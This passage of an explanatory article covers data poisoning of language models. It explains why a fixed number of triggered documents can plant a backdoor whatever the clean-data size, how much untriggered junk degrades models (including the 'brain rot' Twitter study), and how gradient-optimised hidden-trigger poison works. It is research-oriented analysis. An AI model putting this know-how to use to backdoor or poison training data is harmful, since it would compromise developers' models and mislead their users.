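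This attack makes the service slow and expensive without reducing accuracy. Like other energy-latency attacks, it falls under NIST's definition of availability, and *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the harm as a loss of service for legitimate users. It is harder to classify by technique, because Gao and colleagues use data poisoning to carry out an energy-latency attack. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that grew out of work at Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the two as separate types.

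In all these cases the poisoned model passes ordinary quality tests. "Denial-of-service poisoning" can mean that a model's answers become nonsense or that they become endless, but readers can be fairly sure that its normal performance is intact.

### Why a constant number can be enough

In the experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data. The experiments don't establish why, but the most likely explanation is that the trigger phrase doesn't occur in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts the backdoor.

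The one-number model can illustrate this with a small addition. Its clean points have an average of 2, so training gives w = 2. Now add a second number, v, which counts only if the trigger is present:

output = w + v with the trigger, w without it

The poison points carry the trigger and have the value 10. Clean points carry no trigger, so v does not affect their loss. The total loss is lowest at w = 2 and v = 8, regardless of the number of clean points. A single poison point is enough to produce this result if training reaches the minimum.

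If training uses each example only once, the result depends on the number of poison points but still not on the number of clean ones. Suppose clean data keep w at 2 and each poison point moves v by 1% of the remaining distance to 8. Then v is 5.1 after 100 poison points, 7.4 after 250 and 7.9 after 500, regardless of how many clean points come in between.

Without a trigger, the poison has to change w itself, and every clean point pulls w back towards 2. To raise w to 2.8 with poison points at 10, the attacker needs one poison point for every nine clean ones, so a dataset of nine million clean points requires a million poison points.

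A real network differs from this model in at least two ways. Its output after the trigger stayed almost normal for the first hundred or so poisoned documents and then deteriorated quickly, whereas v rises fastest at the start. A network also has no parameters reserved for the trigger, so training on clean data can disturb what it has learned. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on only clean text. They also needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same training step, and suspect that a model must be trained on poisoned data for a certain number of successive steps to learn the behaviour.

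In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) give a more general analysis of a very simple classifier with one nonlinear unit. They study how strong a trigger must be (how far it must shift the input) for a backdoor to work when the attacker alters a fraction π of one class. As π shrinks, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, but only as π^(−1/4) for a classifier that can learn a feature that detects the trigger. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must therefore be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about three times as strong for the other. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs scales as π², so a tenth of the poison causes about a hundredth of the loss.

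That helps explain how a backdoor can work when only a tiny fraction of the data is poisoned, while ordinary performance stays intact. It doesn't quite predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, because adding clean data lowers π, and the trigger would then have to become somewhat stronger. Seddik and Seddik claim only that their theory is consistent with the results for language models.

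### How much gibberish it takes to harm ordinary output

A rough calculation shows how much more poison an attacker would need without a trigger. Suppose a share ε of the training text is poison, spread evenly over all topics, and nothing in the preceding text reveals whether poison or normal text comes next. The model can then do no better than multiply its usual probabilities by 1 − ε and give the remainder to the poison. Its loss on normal text rises by at most:

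−ln(1 − ε)

This divides the probability of each normal token by at most 1/(1 − ε), so perplexity rises by the same factor. Perplexity rises by about 0.1% with 0.1% poison and by 11% with 10% poison, and it doubles with 50%. At the 0.00016% that was enough to backdoor the largest model, the effect would be far too small to measure.

The limit assumes the model is large enough and trained well enough to learn both kinds of text. A real model might lose more because it spends some of its capacity on the poison. But Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* that random noise raised the loss by much less than its share of the data. One reason may be that noise is easy to recognise after the first few tokens, so a model can learn to predict it separately. They add that performance on later tasks may still suffer, since it doesn't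 depend on this loss alone.

The effect of poisoned text depends on its share of the training text on the same topic. Poison that makes up 0.1% of all training text can be most of the text that compares two particular printers, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues could change a model's answers to such questions without a trigger. To make a model worse at everything, an attacker would need a large share of the text on every topic.

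The Poison Fountain campaign, which offers faulty code to AI companies' crawlers, faces the same difficulty. Its code carries no trigger and competes with all the working code on the web, so its organisers have little reason to expect that a constant 250 documents would be enough. Their case is closer to that of image classifiers, for which Lu and colleagues found that the amount of poison must reach a minimum fraction relative to the clean data.

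### Language models that get worse on junk text

The clearest measurements of untriggered damage come from a study without an attacker. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on Twitter posts. They defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts were short and very popular, while control posts were long and had drawn no reaction. In the second, another language model sorted posts by content, and those with superficial topics or attention-seeking language counted as junk.

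After the Twitter posts, every model trained on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. The table shows Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores, out of 100, on science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning and on tasks that require finding information in a long text. The percentages are shares of the added Twitter text, not of all the model's training data.

| Junk in the added text (%) | Reasoning, popular short posts | Long texts, popular short posts | Reasoning, superficial posts | Long texts, superficial posts |
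|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50 | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80 | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100 | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Without any Twitter posts, the model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on long texts. With 20% junk, it did about as well as with none. Popular short posts did serious harm only when they made up about half of the mixture or more, and superficial posts only when they made up all of it. This is the expected pattern if clean data counteract general degradation.

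The amount of text was small in absolute terms, however. The popular short posts contained roughly 1.2 million tokens, about three times as many as the 250 gibberish documents. The text could do so much damage because the model trained on it last, with little or no better text alongside. The 2017 autoencoder attack had the same advantage when it updated a finished classifier on poison alone. Adding the same posts to a pretraining set of hundreds of billions of tokens would probably achieve nothing.

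Some of the drop reflects skipped reasoning more than lost ability. After training on popular short posts, the model had answered without reasoning first in 84% of its reasoning failures, which is unsurprising given the length of the posts. The difference in length between junk and control posts may also explain much of the decline on long texts. But length isn't the whole cause, since junk that Xing and colleagues selected by popularity alone still lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with the control.

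The damage was hard to repair. After training on up to 50,000 instruction examples or, separately, up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, the best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original model on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts. More clean data might have closed the gap, since these amounts are tiny compared with normal pretraining.

### Optimised poison for language models

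The documents in the gibberish experiments contain random tokens, and Twitter users wrote the junk posts for other purposes. Neither was optimized to do as much damage as possible. Optimized poison often did many times as much damage to image classifiers as crude poison, so these results may understate what an attacker could do to a language model.

Such poison is harder to compute for text than for images because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly in the direction of the gradient. Keyword counts in PDF files posed the same problem. Still, the metagradient method of Engstrom and colleagues has worked on models as large as the second-smallest one in the 2025 gibberish experiments, though they used it for an availability attack only on an image classifier.

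At least one attack has used gradient-based poison in pretraining a language model. Souly and colleagues describe this 2025 attack by Bouaziz and others, who optimised texts so that a model learned to give a chosen response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. Searching the data for the prompt would not find this kind of poison. But the attack is again a backdoor, and it does not show how much optimised text could lower a language model's performance on ordinary prompts.
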